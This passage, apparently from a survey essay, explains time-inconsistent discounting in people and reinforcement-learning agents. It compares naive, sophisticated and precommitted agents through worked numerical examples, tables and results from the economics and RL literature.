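| 0.6 | 1 day | 2 days | never does it |
| 1 (fully naive) | none | 1 day | never does it |

A small error is harmless in this example, and O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that for any given set of tasks, an agent that is close enough to sophisticated does not procrastinate. But they also prove that for any error, however small, there are tasks that the agent will put off for ever. If the benefit is 9.8 a day, an agent with β = 0.5 and β̂ = 0.51 tolerates a delay of one day, which saves 5 and loses 4.9. It expects its later selves to tolerate no delay, because with β = 0.51 a day's delay would save 4.9 and lose almost 5. So every day it plans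 to do the task the next day, and it forgoes 9.8 a day for ever to avoid a single cost of 10.

Offering the agent a better task can also stop it from doing anything. Suppose a fully naive agent with β = 0.5 can do a task that takes 5 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit a day. After discounting, a day's delay would save 2.5 units of effort and lose 3 of benefit, so the agent does the task immediately. If it can instead choose a task that takes 30 units of effort and brings 10 of benefit a day, it prefers that one for its long-run benefit. Delaying the larger task by a day saves 15 and loses 5, so the agent always plans to do it tomorrow and never does either task. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that this is why someone might invest in a pension plan with one option but put off choosing from a menu of several.

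Kleinberg and colleagues find that an agent's worst-case cost depends on whether it underestimates or overestimates its bias. Suppose the cost of finishing a task grows at each step by a factor between 1/β̂ and 1/β. At each step, the agent prefers to wait but expects its next self to finish, because it believes that self will be too weakly biased to wait again. In the worst case, an agent that underestimates its bias even slightly can therefore incur exponentially more cost than necessary, like a fully naive one. An agent that overestimates its bias, so that β̂ is less than β, incurs at most 1/β̂ times the lowest possible cost.

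### Projection bias

An agent can also misjudge what its later selves will like. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people usually foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate the size of the change. They write u(c,s) for the satisfaction from consuming c in a state s, such as being hungry or addicted. A person who is now in state s′ predicts the satisfaction in state s as

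(1 − α) · u(c,s) + α · u(c,s′)

The person predicts correctly when α = 0 and expects no change when α = 1. They have projection bias whenever α is above 0.

Their evidence includes another part of Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment. Office workers chose a snack that they would receive a week later, either just after lunch or at a time of day when they would probably be hungry. Some were hungry when they chose and some had just eaten. The table gives the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack.

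| When choosing | Will be hungry | Will have eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78 | 42 |
| Has eaten | 56 | 26 |

If the people whose present and future hunger matched chose according to their true tastes, hunger raises the share of unhealthy choices by 52 percentage points, from 26% to 78%. Hungry people who expected to have eaten adjusted their choices by only 36 points, and people who had eaten but expected to be hungry adjusted theirs by 30. Loewenstein and colleagues report similar errors in predictions about serious illness and the value of possessions. They value the evidence on hunger because people have experienced changes in hunger many times.

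Projection bias can make a person abandon a plan even if they don't discount the future. Loewenstein and colleagues give the example of a student who starts smoking and plans to quit after graduation. Suppose quitting has a benefit of 6, and its discomfort counts as 2 to someone who is not addicted and 10 to someone who is. If the student gives their current, unaddicted state a weight of α = 0.7, they predict a discomfort of 0.3 · 10 + 0.7 · 2 = 4.4, which is less than the benefit, so they plan to quit. After graduation the discomfort is 10, which is more than the benefit, and the student keeps smoking.

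In reinforcement-learning terms, partial naivety is an error about the later selves' discount function, and projection bias is an error about their reward function. In both cases, an agent that does not know its preferences will shift (β̂ = 1 or α = 1) has no reason to prepare, while an agent that underestimates the shift may take precautions that are too weak.

### Whether reflection cures naivety

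A naive agent that notices it breaks its plans could use its past behaviour to predict what its later selves will do. Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, turned this idea into an algorithm. Their agent has to decide when to stop, and must stop by time T. The algorithm starts with the naive policy. In each later round, every self chooses its best action, assuming that all the selves after it will act as they did in the previous round. Once the policy no longer changes, the algorithm ends and the agent is sophisticated.

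Hu and Zhou prove that this takes at most T − 1 rounds. The self at time T has no choice, and the self at T − 1 only compares stopping now with stopping at T, so the naive agent gets the last two steps right. Each round then corrects at least one earlier step.

They also give a formula for tasks with an immediate cost. Stopping means doing the task, which costs c and brings a later reward v, and the reward falls by k for every day of delay. Doing the task now is worth βv − c, and doing it j days from now is worth β(v − jk − c). The agent prefers to act now only if the alternative is a delay of at least

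ϱ = (1 − β)c/(βk), rounded up

days. If ϱ is 1, the naive agent acts immediately and has nothing to learn. Otherwise it becomes sophisticated after

2 · ((T + 1)/ϱ, rounded up, minus 1)

rounds. With c = 10, k = 4 and β = 0.5, ϱ is 3. If T = 7 and v = 40, the formula gives four rounds, which proceed as follows.

| Round | Days on which the agent would do the task if it were still undone | Day it does the task | v minus delay losses and c |
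|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 0 | 30 |
| 2 | 4, 7 | 4 | 14 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 4, 7 | 0 | 30 |
| 4 (sophisticated) | 1, 4, 7 | 1 | 26 |

The policy does not improve steadily. Once the agent knows that it would otherwise wait until day 7, it does the task immediately. After seeing this, it trusts its later selves again and delays. The formula overestimates the number of rounds by one when T is a multiple of ϱ. For T = 4 and ϱ = 2, it gives four rounds, more than the general limit of T − 1, but the policy settles after three.

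Hu and Zhou propose using the number of rounds to measure how time-inconsistent an agent is. This works in their example of a gambler who distorts probabilities, where a strong distortion takes two rounds to correct and a weak one takes one. But it conflicts with their formula for immediate costs. With c = 10, k = 4 and T = 29, an agent with β = 0.6 needs 28 rounds, while a much more biased agent with β = 0.2 needs only four.

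The result also depends on the deadline. Without one, the naive agent in this example never does the task. In the next round, each self expects later selves never to do it, so each would act immediately. In the round after that, each self expects the next to act, so they all wait. The policy keeps alternating between acting immediately and waiting, without ever settling.

The agent must also know what it would do on days it never reaches. In round 1 of the table, it does the task on day 0, so someone repeating the problem in real life would not learn that they would have waited on day 5. O'Donoghue and Rabin doubt that people learn about their bias quickly or apply the lesson to new situations. They suggest that even a person who recognises the general problem may keep underestimating it in particular cases.

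Reflection can also leave the agent worse off. In Hu and Zhou's other example, an immediate reward grows until time T. Suppose it reaches 100 on day 20 and is 10 per cent smaller for each day earlier, and that β = 0.5. The naive agent plans to wait for the 100, which it values at 50, but takes 53.1 on day 14. After one round of reflection, it expects to do this and therefore takes 28.2 on day 8. After two rounds it takes 15.0 on day 2, and after three it takes 12.2 on day 0. Hu and Zhou's formula gives four rounds for this case, although the policy stops changing after three. The fully sophisticated agent, which predicts its later selves correctly, therefore collects 12.2, less than a quarter of the naive agent's reward.

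## Sophisticated agents, which plan around their later selves

A sophisticated agent can predict its later selves' actions but cannot choose them, so it takes those actions as given when it plans.

### The game among selves

Lattimore and Hutter, like Laibson, describe this as a game in which each self controls only one time step. The selves' choices together produce a single sequence of rewards, which each self values using its own column of the discount matrix.

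In an equilibrium policy, which game theorists call a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no self gains by deviating alone, even in situations the agent would never reach by following the policy. Those situations matter because a self deciding whether to act now has to know what would happen if it waited.

If the task has a last step, backward induction finds an equilibrium policy. The last self has no successor, so it takes the action it likes best. The self before it treats that action as given and chooses its own, and so on back to the present. In a Markov decision process, let V_t^j(s) be the value, by the weights of the self at time j, of what the agent will actually do from time t onwards. The self at time t chooses the action a with the highest value of

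d_t^t · r(s,a) + expected value of V_{t+1}^t(s′)

and each earlier self j values that choice at

V_t^j(s) = d_t^j · r(s,a) + expected value of V_{t+1}^j(s′)

Unlike in the naive agent's calculation, the weights of each date choose that date's action, and today's weights only evaluate the result.

Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the sophisticated agent chooses the action that maximizes r(s,a) + βγ E[V(s′)], where V(s′) is the exponentially discounted return from the actions its later selves will take. The naive agent replaces V with V*, the best possible return.

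Lattimore and Hutter illustrate backward induction with an agent whose first self weights rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2. Its second self weights rewards at steps 2 and 3 by 3 and 1. At step 1, the agent can take a reward of 4 and get nothing afterwards, or take a reward of 1 and continue. If it continues, its second self chooses either 3 at step 2, or 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3.

| Rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Value to the first self | Value to the second self |
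|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The first self would most like the rewards 1, 1, 3, which it values at 9. But the second self would change this plan to 1, 3, 0, which the first self values at only 5. The sophisticated agent therefore takes the option with a guaranteed value of 8. A naive agent would start on the plan worth 9 and end up with the one worth 5.

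### Existence and uniqueness

Backward induction needs a last step to start from, but Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium policy also exists in endless environments under three assumptions. The agent has finitely many possible actions and observations, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and for every self and every policy, the expected value of the rewards after time t approaches zero as t grows. Weights with a finite sum guarantee the third condition, but hyperbolic weights do not.

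The proof removes all rewards after some time T and uses backward induction to find an equilibrium policy for the shortened problem. It repeats this for later and later cut-offs. The resulting policies always include a sequence whose members agree on more and more of the early steps. The policy they approach is an equilibrium of the endless problem, because the rewards beyond the cut-off matter less and less as the cut-off moves later.

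There may be several such policies. In the stopping problem with a reward of t/(t + 1) at step t, consider again the agent that counts only the current step and the next, which never stops if it is naive. If its next self will stop, the current self prefers to wait, because the next reward is slightly larger. If its next self will wait, the current self prefers to stop, because it gives no weight to a reward two steps away. The selves must therefore alternate, and they can do so in two ways:

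- The selves at odd steps stop, so the agent collects 1/2 at step 1.
- The selves at even steps stop, so the agent collects 2/3 at step 2.

A final date would leave only one of these equilibria. If step 100 is the last chance to stop, the self at step 100 stops, the one at step 99 waits, and the selves keep alternating back to step 2, where the agent stops and collects 2/3. If the last chance is step 101, the agent stops at step 1 and collects 1/2. Odd and even cut-offs lead to different equilibria of the endless problem, however distant the cut-off is.

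Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self can pick the better of the two, since it moves first. It would wait and expect the second self to stop. But the second self can use the same argument, switch to the odd pattern and wait for 3/4 at step 3. If every self reasoned this way, the agent would never stop. Lattimore and Hutter are surprised by how little work there is on choosing between equilibria, and regard the problem as another reason to use time-consistent weights.

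Lattimore and Hutter cite two earlier existence results for particular continuous cases, *On the existence of a consistent course of action when tastes are changing* (Peleg and Yaari, 1973) and *Consistent plans* (Goldman, 1980). In *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, Cao and Wang (2026) proved that an equilibrium exists even with infinitely many states and unbounded rewards, provided that the agent may randomise and the rewards do not grow too fast. They first show that an equilibrium exists when the agent gets a small bonus for choosing at random, and then let the bonus shrink to zero. They note that an equilibrium without randomisation may not exist even with finitely many states. This need not contradict Lattimore and Hutter's result, because their policies can depend on the agent's whole history.

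Lattimore and Hutter show that a sophisticated agent is not, in general, an ordinary maximiser with a different list of weights. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent faces the three-step example above or a version in which the second self's immediate reward is 1 instead of 3. In the changed version, the second self prefers to take 1 and then 3 (6 against 3), so the first self can rely on getting the 9 and turns down the 4.

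An agent with a single list of weights can't behave like this. If it takes the 4 in the original version, it must rank 4, 0, 0 at least as high as 1, 1, 3. It would then take the 4 in the other version too, unless it is indifferent and breaks the tie differently. A reward of 3 that the sophisticated agent never collects still affects its choice, because that reward would tempt its second self.

For some preferences, naive and sophisticated agents make the same plan. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives two sufficient conditions for this when agents consume a single good. Under these conditions, one unchanging utility function represents the shared plan.

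### Four Saturdays

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) compares naive and sophisticated people who have to do something exactly once. In one example, a cinema shows four films on successive Saturdays, and a person with β = 0.5 and γ = 1 values them at 3, 5, 8 and 13.

In one version, the person must write a report on one of the four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The report brings the same later benefit whenever it is finished, so only the missed film matters. For each agent, the table compares the value of the film it would miss by writing now with half the value of the film it expects to miss if it waits.

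| Saturday | Cost of writing now | Naive agent expects | Sophisticated agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5, so it waits | 2.5, so it waits |
| 2 | 5 | 4, so it waits | 6.5, so it writes |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5, so it waits | 6.5, so it would wait |
| 4 | 13 | no choice, so it writes | no choice |

The naive agent plans each week to write the report the following week, changes its mind each time, and misses the best film. The sophisticated agent knows that it would not write the report on the third Saturday and would miss the best film if it waited past the second, so it writes the report on the second. A time-consistent person with β = 1 would write it on the first.

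In the other version, the person has a ticket for only one of the films. The reward is immediate, so waiting is attractive only if the later film is worth more than twice as much as today's.

| Saturday | Value of going now | Naive agent expects | Sophisticated agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.5, so it waits | 2.5, so it goes |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5, so it waits | 4, so it would go |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5, so it goes | 6.5, so it would go |
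| 4 | 13 | – | – |

The time-consistent agent waits for the film worth 13. The naive agent plans to do the same but gives in and goes on the third Saturday. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would give in on the third Saturday, so if it were still waiting on the second, it would go then. Because it foresees this too, it goes on the first Saturday, to the worst film of the four.

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, in problems of this kind, a sophisticated agent never acts later than a naive one with the same preferences. A naive agent expects its later selves to choose the remaining date that it now prefers, so waiting always looks at least as good to it as it does to a sophisticated agent. Acting sooner helps an agent that tends to procrastinate, but it usually hurts one that tends to act too early.

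To measure the effect, O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a self before the first period that has no decision to make and weighs all the periods equally. By this standard, the report has a cost of 13 for the naive agent and 5 for the sophisticated one, while the ticket has a value of 8 for the naive agent and 3 for the sophisticated one. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when costs are immediate, the sophisticated agent always does at least as well as the naive one. If the sophisticated agent acts earlier than the naive one, it does so even though it exaggerates the immediate cost, so acting earlier must also be better when all periods count equally.

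There is no such guarantee in either direction when rewards are immediate. Suppose an agent can choose a pleasure of 3 this week, a pleasure of 11 next week followed by a loss of 13, or a pleasure of 8 the week after. The naive agent waits for the 8, but next week it values the tempting option at 11 − 6.5 = 4.5 and the 8 at only 4, so it takes the tempting option and ends up with a net loss of 2. The sophisticated agent predicts that it would give in next week, so it takes the 3 now.

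Sophistication can even make a present-biased agent do an unpleasant task too early. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, someone must miss a sports broadcast to write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday.

| Day | Later benefit of the paper | Cost of the missed broadcast | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Saturday | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Sunday | 18 | 13 | 5 |

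A time-consistent person writes the paper on Saturday, and the naive agent writes it on Sunday. With β = 0.5, someone who has not written the paper by Saturday values writing it then at 9 − 8 = 1 and writing it on Sunday at 2.5, so they put it off. The sophisticated agent predicts this on Friday. It values writing immediately at 6 − 3 = 3, which is more than the 2.5 it expects from waiting, so it writes on Friday. An observer who saw only the early start would not guess that the agent is biased towards the present.

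### Worst-case costs

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a sophisticated agent's cost is at most 1/β times the lowest possible cost of finishing a task, while a naive agent's cost has no such limit. In the earlier example, ten postponements raise the naive agent's cost from 1 to 57.7. If ten is the maximum number of postponements, a sophisticated agent using backward induction finishes immediately.

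The proof also works backwards from the goal. Let C(s) be the sophisticated agent's total cost from point s and C*(s) the lowest possible cost. Suppose the cheapest route begins with a step to v that costs x, but the agent takes a step to w that costs y. Because it prefers this step,

y + βC(w) ≤ x + βC(v)

Dividing by β, and using the fact that y is no larger than y/β, gives

C(s) = y + C(w) ≤ x/β + C(v)

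If the agent's total cost from v is at most 1/β times the minimum, the right-hand side is at most (x + C*(v))/β, which is C*(s)/β. The bound holds when only one step remains, because the agent then has no choice, so by induction it holds from the start.

The bound can't be improved. With β = 0.5, an agent that can do a task at a cost of 1 today or 1.99 tomorrow will wait, because it counts tomorrow's cost as 0.995. Sophistication makes no difference, because the agent predicts its behaviour correctly but still gives tomorrow's costs only half weight.

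A sophisticated agent can also pay up to almost 1/β times as much as a naive one. Suppose β = 0.5 and there are two routes to the goal:

- One route costs 10 now. At the next step, the agent can finish for 1, or wait at no cost and finish for 1.9 a step later.
- The other route costs nothing now and 21.8 at the next step.

The naive agent expects finishing the first route to add 1, so it counts that route as 10.5, against 10.9 for the other, and takes it. It then prefers waiting (0.95) to finishing immediately (1), which brings its total to 11.9. The sophisticated agent predicts the wait, so it counts the first route as 10.95 and takes the other, for a total of 21.8. Its correct prediction raises its figure for the first route by only 0.45, but that is enough to make it choose a much worse route.

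When an agent can abandon a task, foresight prevents it from starting something it won't finish, but can also help it finish what it has started. The student who dropped out of the three-week course would complete it if she were sophisticated. She would know in week 2 that she would give up in week 3 if both projects were still undone, so she would do one in week 2 and the other in week 3. In week 2, she counts the total cost of this plan as 6 and the reward as 8.

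Kleinberg and colleagues found that a larger reward can make a sophisticated agent refuse a task. Suppose β = 0.5, so the agent halves future costs and rewards, and the first step costs 3. After that step, the agent can finish for 3, or delay at no cost and finish for 5 one step later. It starts if half the reward is at least 3 plus half the cost it expects to pay later.

| Reward at the end | Reward after halving | What the agent would do after the first step | Cost as seen at the start | Result |
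|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4.5 | finish for 3 | 4.5 | completes the task |
| 10 | 5 | delay, then pay 5 | 5.5 | refuses to start |
| 11 | 5.5 | delay, then pay 5 | 5.5 | completes the task |

With a reward of 9, the agent would give up if it delayed, because the final cost of 5 would exceed the reward's discounted value of 4.5. Its middle self therefore finishes promptly. With a reward of 10, the last self would accept the cost of 5, so the middle self can safely delay, but that delay makes the total cost too high for the first self.

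When the agent collects rewards and has no costs, the ranking of the two types reverses. A naive agent is guaranteed at least β times the best possible total, but a sophisticated agent's share of that total can shrink exponentially as the task gets longer, even when its present bias is slight. Kleinberg and colleagues use a single reward that grows at each step by a factor slightly below 1/β. With β = 0.95, suppose the reward starts at 1 and grows by 5 per cent a step for 100 steps, to 131.5. At any step before the last, the agent values the next reward at 0.95 · 1.05 = 0.9975 times the current one. The sophisticated agent expects its next self to take the reward immediately, so it takes the 1 now. The naive agent plans to wait for the 131.5 until one step before the end, when it takes 125.2.

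### Who saves more

A person who is saving has to choose an amount in every period, not just a date. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, study an agent that divides a fixed stock of wealth between a known number of periods. Its satisfaction from consuming an amount c is

u(c) = c^(1−θ)/(1 − θ)

where θ measures how strongly the agent dislikes uneven consumption. Logarithmic utility is the case θ = 1, for which Pollak had found that naive and sophisticated agents behave alike.

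Groneck and colleagues prove that in every period, the sophisticated agent saves at least as large a share of its wealth as the naive agent if θ is above 1, and at most as large a share if θ is below 1. The shares differ whenever the two agents expect different behaviour from their later selves. The result holds for any positive discount weights, including those of an agent biased towards the future. For three periods with β = 0.5 and γ = 1, their formulas give the following shares.

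| θ | Spent in period 1, naive | Spent in period 1, sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 69.0% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 41.4% | 41.1% |

Without present bias, the agent would spend a third.

The two agents differ because they expect their savings to be worth different amounts. The first self gives periods 2 and 3 equal weight, so it would like to split its savings equally between them, and the naive agent expects this to happen. In fact the second self will spend more than half. If it spends a share m of the savings, the value of saving a little more is proportional to

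m^(1−θ) + (1 − m)^(1−θ)

With θ = 2, the expression equals 4 for an equal split but 4.12 for the actual split, in which the second self spends 58.6 per cent. The sophisticated agent saves more because period 3 will be so short of money that a little extra is worth a lot. With θ = 0.5, the second self spends 80 per cent, and the expression falls from 1.41 for an equal split to 1.34. Savings are then worth less because a later self will spend them badly, so the sophisticated agent spends more now. With θ = 1, the expression equals 2 for any split.

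Published values of θ are both above and below 1. Groneck and colleagues note that macroeconomists often use about 2, while some work in finance uses 0.5. Making people aware of their inconsistency could therefore increase or reduce their saving. In a longer simulation with θ = 2, the difference in consumption between naive and sophisticated agents ranges from −0.8 per cent in the first period to 1.4 per cent in the last.

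The result depends on each later self spending the same share of its wealth however much it inherits. Borrowing limits and some kinds of uncertainty about income break this condition. The amount an agent saves today then affects the share its next self will spend. Only the sophisticated agent takes this into account, so the two types can differ even with logarithmic utility.

### Whether an agent should play an equilibrium

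Lattimore and Hutter call an equilibrium policy "arguably rational", but they doubt that an agent should always follow it.

The cinema ticket shows why. In equilibrium the person sees the film worth 3, and the later selves get nothing. If the person waited for the fourth Saturday, the first three selves would value the outcome at 6.5 each and the last at 13, so every self would be better off. Even the naive agent's choice of the third film is better for the first three selves and no worse for the fourth. The equilibrium in the three-step example has the same flaw, since the rewards 1, 1, 3 would be better for both selves (9 against 8, and 6 against 0).

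O'Donoghue and Rabin compare the ticket example to a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat a known number of times. Both players would gain from cooperating throughout, but each expects the other to defect in the last round. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

One reply is that the self that has to choose cannot get the better outcomes. On the third Saturday the person will value the current film at 8 and the next at 6.5, whatever they had planned, so they will not wait. The second self foresees this and will not wait either, so waiting gets the first self only 2.5. On this view, the fault lies in the agent's preferences and its inability to commit, and the equilibrium policy does as well as they allow. O'Donoghue and Rabin use the equilibrium to predict what a person with accurate beliefs will do and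 judge whether the result is good by a separate standard.

The reply rests on the assumption that the third self will ignore the plan. Defenders of resolute choice reject this assumption because they hold that having adopted a plan can give an agent a reason to carry it out.

Lattimore and Hutter also defend the equilibrium on the grounds that it may greatly reduce the first self's loss when the weights are very inconsistent. It does so in the stopping problem and the three-step example. In the cinema ticket example, however, the first self values the equilibrium at 3 and the naive agent's outcome at 4. The defence also assumes that the agent knows the weights of all its later selves, and even a slight underestimate of present bias can bring back the naive agent's exponential costs.

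The sophisticated agent would prefer not to play the game. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that on the first Saturday it would, if it could, commit itself to the third film, which it values at 4, or to the fourth, which it values at 6.5, while the naive agent would see no need to commit itself.

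## Precommitted agents, which bind their later selves

A precommitted agent can make its later selves follow its first self's plan by removing their other options, or it can follow the plan while those options remain open.

### Removing options

Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2017) illustrate the first method with Odysseus. He knew the Sirens' song would make him want to sail into the rocks, so he had himself tied up beforehand. Anything that removes or penalizes a later option is a commitment device. In a Markov decision process, an agent uses one by taking an action that leads to states where some actions are unavailable or penalized.

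The hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 from the earlier example can have $100 on day 31 or $110 on day 32. On day 1 it values the $110 at $3.44 and the $100, which it would end up taking, at $3.23. A sophisticated agent would therefore pay up to $0.21 on day 1 to have the $100 option removed, while a naive agent would pay nothing.

A large enough fine for taking the $100 also works. The day-31 self values the payments at $100 and $55, so an immediate fine must be more than $45. A fine due a day later must be more than $90, because the day-31 self discounts it by half. The size of the fine doesn't matter to the day-1 self, which expects never to pay it.

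The agent must get the device while it still prefers the $110. On day 23 it already prefers the $100 and would refuse the device even if it were free. In general, it prefers the $110 only if the $100 is more than 10 − 1/k days away, which is nine days for k = 1 and five for k = 0.2. If k is below 0.1, it always prefers to wait and needs no device.

*Restricting Temptations* (Crockett, Braams and colleagues, 2013) compared precommitment with willpower, defined as the effortful inhibition of impulses. People chose large delayed rewards more often when they could restrict their access to temptation, and the difference was greater for more impulsive people.

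### Keeping to a plan unbound

A commitment device may be expensive or unavailable, and it may still bind the agent after circumstances change. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen argued that a rational agent can sometimes do without one. A resolute agent carries out its plan because it adopted that plan, even though it could still do something else.

McClennen argues that resolute agents do better by their own standards. In the cinema ticket example, a resolute person waits for the film worth 13 instead of settling for the one worth 3. Waiting is better for every self and requires no commitment device.

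Critics object that the self on the third Saturday has no reason to comply, because it prefers that day's film and can no longer affect what earlier selves did. They hold that a rational choice depends only on what the agent can still get.

McClennen replies that this principle is questionable because an agent that follows it ends up with the film worth 3. He treats the plan as cooperation between selves. The third self has a ticket only because two earlier selves gave up their films, and they would not have done that if they had expected the third self to use it on the third Saturday.

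The reply is a good reason to be the kind of agent that keeps its plans, but a less convincing reason for the third self to wait, because by then the earlier selves have already made their sacrifice.

The appeal to mutual benefit also fails in some cases where a commitment device would work. If the hyperbolic discounter resolutely waits for the $110, its day-1 self gains, but its day-31 self gets something it values at 55 instead of the $100 a sophisticated agent's day-31 self would have had. A defender of resolute choice would need another reason for the day-31 self to give way, for example that the day-1 self's preferences have more authority.

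### One special first action

The designer of an artificial agent can make it keep to a plan by storing the first self's policy and running it. Eshwar (2025), in *Teaching Precommitted Agents*, showed that under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, an agent with this policy chooses its first action by a special rule and then follows the policy that is optimal under exponential discounting.

To see why, suppose the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a policy π. The value of this plan to the first self is

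r(s,a) + βγ · expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …) = r(s,a) + βγ · expected value of V_π(s′)

where V_π(s′) is the exponentially discounted return from the next state. For any first action, the plan is best if V_π(s′) is as large as possible. The ordinary exponential-discounting policy achieves the maximum, V*(s′), in every state, so the agent should follow it from the second step. The best first action is then the one that maximises

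r(s,a) + βγ · expected value of V*(s′)

The naive agent uses this formula at every step, while the precommitted agent uses it only once.

Eshwar's example is a shop that can hold two items. Each item costs 5 to buy and sells for 9, and each unsold item costs 2 a day to store. Customers want no items with probability 0.2, one with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.5. With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.9, each order has the following values when the shop is empty.

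| Items ordered | Expected profit today | Value to today's self | Value with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.31 | 31.05 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 11.38 | 33.75 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10.55 | 34.50 |

The first self's best plan is to order one item today and restock to two items every day from tomorrow. A naive owner makes this plan every morning but carries out only its first step, so the shop never has more than one item. Its average profit is 2.8 a day, compared with 3.8 for a shop that restocks to two.

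Sophistication doesn't help here. If the owner expects later selves to stock only one item, ordering one today is worth 9.36 and ordering two is worth 8.58, so stocking one item is also an equilibrium policy. Today's self gets the 11.38 only if it can bind its later selves.

Eshwar also states a more general theorem, that any policy has the same value as some plan that uses one rule for the first step and another for every later step. This is true for any one starting state, but not always for all starting states at once. Suppose the agent can collect 0 or 1 at every step in state B, and state A leads to B after one unrewarded step. With γ = 0.9, a policy that collects 0 at the first step and 1 at every later step is worth 9 from either state. A fixed rule worth 9 from B would be worth only 8.1 from A. This doesn't affect the result about the best plan, because the exponential-discounting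 policy is optimal from every state.

### A learner that chooses to bind itself

An agent can also learn to precommit without being designed to follow a stored plan. *A Reinforcement Learning Model of Precommitment in Decision Making* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2010) models this with temporal-difference learning. In this method, an agent moves its estimate of a state's value towards the reward it receives plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

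The model builds on *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009), in which the agent consists of many "micro-agents". Each micro-agent discounts exponentially with its own γ, but together they discount hyperbolically. In a later review, *Don't Let Me Do That!* (2012), Kurth-Nelson and Redish argue that a system with several discount rates best explains precommitment.

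The two dated payments show why using several discount rates could help. Suppose the agent chooses between two rooms on day 1. The open room offers both the $100 on day 31 and the $110 on day 32, and the locked room offers only the $110. The average of γ^t over all γ between 0 and 1 is 1/(1 + t), so averaging components with evenly spread discount factors gives hyperbolic discounting with k = 1. The table compares three ways of estimating the rooms' values on day 1.

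| What the agent learns | Open room | Locked room | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hyperbolic value per room on day 31, discounted back to day 1 | 3.23 | 1.77 | open |
| Many exponential values, all assuming that it will take the $100 | 3.23 | 3.44 | locked |
| Many exponential values, each assuming its own preferred payment | 3.443 | 3.438 | open |

In the first row, the agent values the open room at 100 and the locked room at 55 on day 31. Applying the same 30-day discount to both leaves their order unchanged, so the agent never precommits. With many exponential values, the farsighted components make up more of the total at long delays, which can reverse the order.

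Having several discount rates is not enough for an agent to precommit, however. The agent in the third row has them too, but its farsighted components value the open room as if the agent will wait there for the $110. Every component therefore values the open room at least as highly as the locked one, so the agent enters the open room and then takes the $100. To precommit, it must learn what it will actually do in the open room, as the agent in the second row does.

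*A Reinforcement Learning Model of Precommitment in Decision Making* predicts that changes to the discount curve, for example through diet or context, may affect whether a person precommits. The limit of 10 − 1/k days shows one way this could happen, since an agent with a steeper curve has to be offered the locked room earlier.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish's results suggested that a rival model, HDTD, could not precommit. HDTD produces hyperbolic discounting by scaling future value by the size of the reward. *Discounting of reward sequences* reports that HDTD can precommit after a small change, which is to make one variable represent the reward still available in a trial instead of the total. The simulations behind this result are unpublished, but they cast doubt on whether an agent needs several discount rates to precommit.

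### Hyperbolic values from exponential ones

In 2019, Fedus and colleagues applied a similar method to deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to estimate values. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* starts from the identity

∫ γ^(kt) dγ = 1/(1 + kt), for γ from 0 to 1

A hyperbolically discounted value is an average of exponentially discounted values. The network learns Q-values for a limited number of discount factors, and a weighted sum of those Q-values approximates the average.

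This averaging is valid only if all the components are computed for the same later policy. Fedus and colleagues hold the policy fixed in their derivation, but describe learning the components by standard Q-learning, which assumes that the agent will always take the action with the highest Q-value. If each component uses its own Q-values to choose that action, the components are computed for different policies, and their average may not match any policy the agent could follow, as in the third row of the table above.

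Their first test could not reveal this problem because the agent made only one choice. It chose among several paths, where path i was i² steps long and ended in a reward of i. An unknown risk of death made hyperbolic discounting appropriate. The hyperbolic agent's value estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for agents with a single exponential discount factor.

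The second test used 19 Atari video games, with three training runs per game. The hyperbolic agent beat Rainbow, a strong existing agent, in 14 of the games. An agent that learned the same set of values but acted on only one exponential discount factor did about as well. Fedus and colleagues concluded that the improvement came from learning about several time horizons at once, not from acting hyperbolically.

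### Plans that depend on elapsed time

Fedus and colleagues' agent applies the same weights at every step, as if each step were the first. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis et al., 2022) objects that the agent's values and policy are therefore static and cannot represent preference reversals. In the paper's model, the value of a future reward depends on the ratio S(τ)/S(t), where S is the discount function, t is the time elapsed since the start and τ is the time of the reward. Except under exponential discounting, this ratio depends on t as well as on the delay τ − t, so the optimal policy must depend on elapsed time.

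The objection is correct for an agent meant to maximise the first self's return. Such an agent should become more patient as time passes, like the agent with anchored hyperbolic weights. But under a static policy, the agent must make the same choice every time it is offered $100 immediately or $110 one step later.

A static policy can still produce the reversal that Strotz described. If the state includes the number of days until each payment, the agent prefers the $110 while both payments are far away but takes the $100 when it is due. It then behaves like a sliding discounter that breaks the plan it made at the start.

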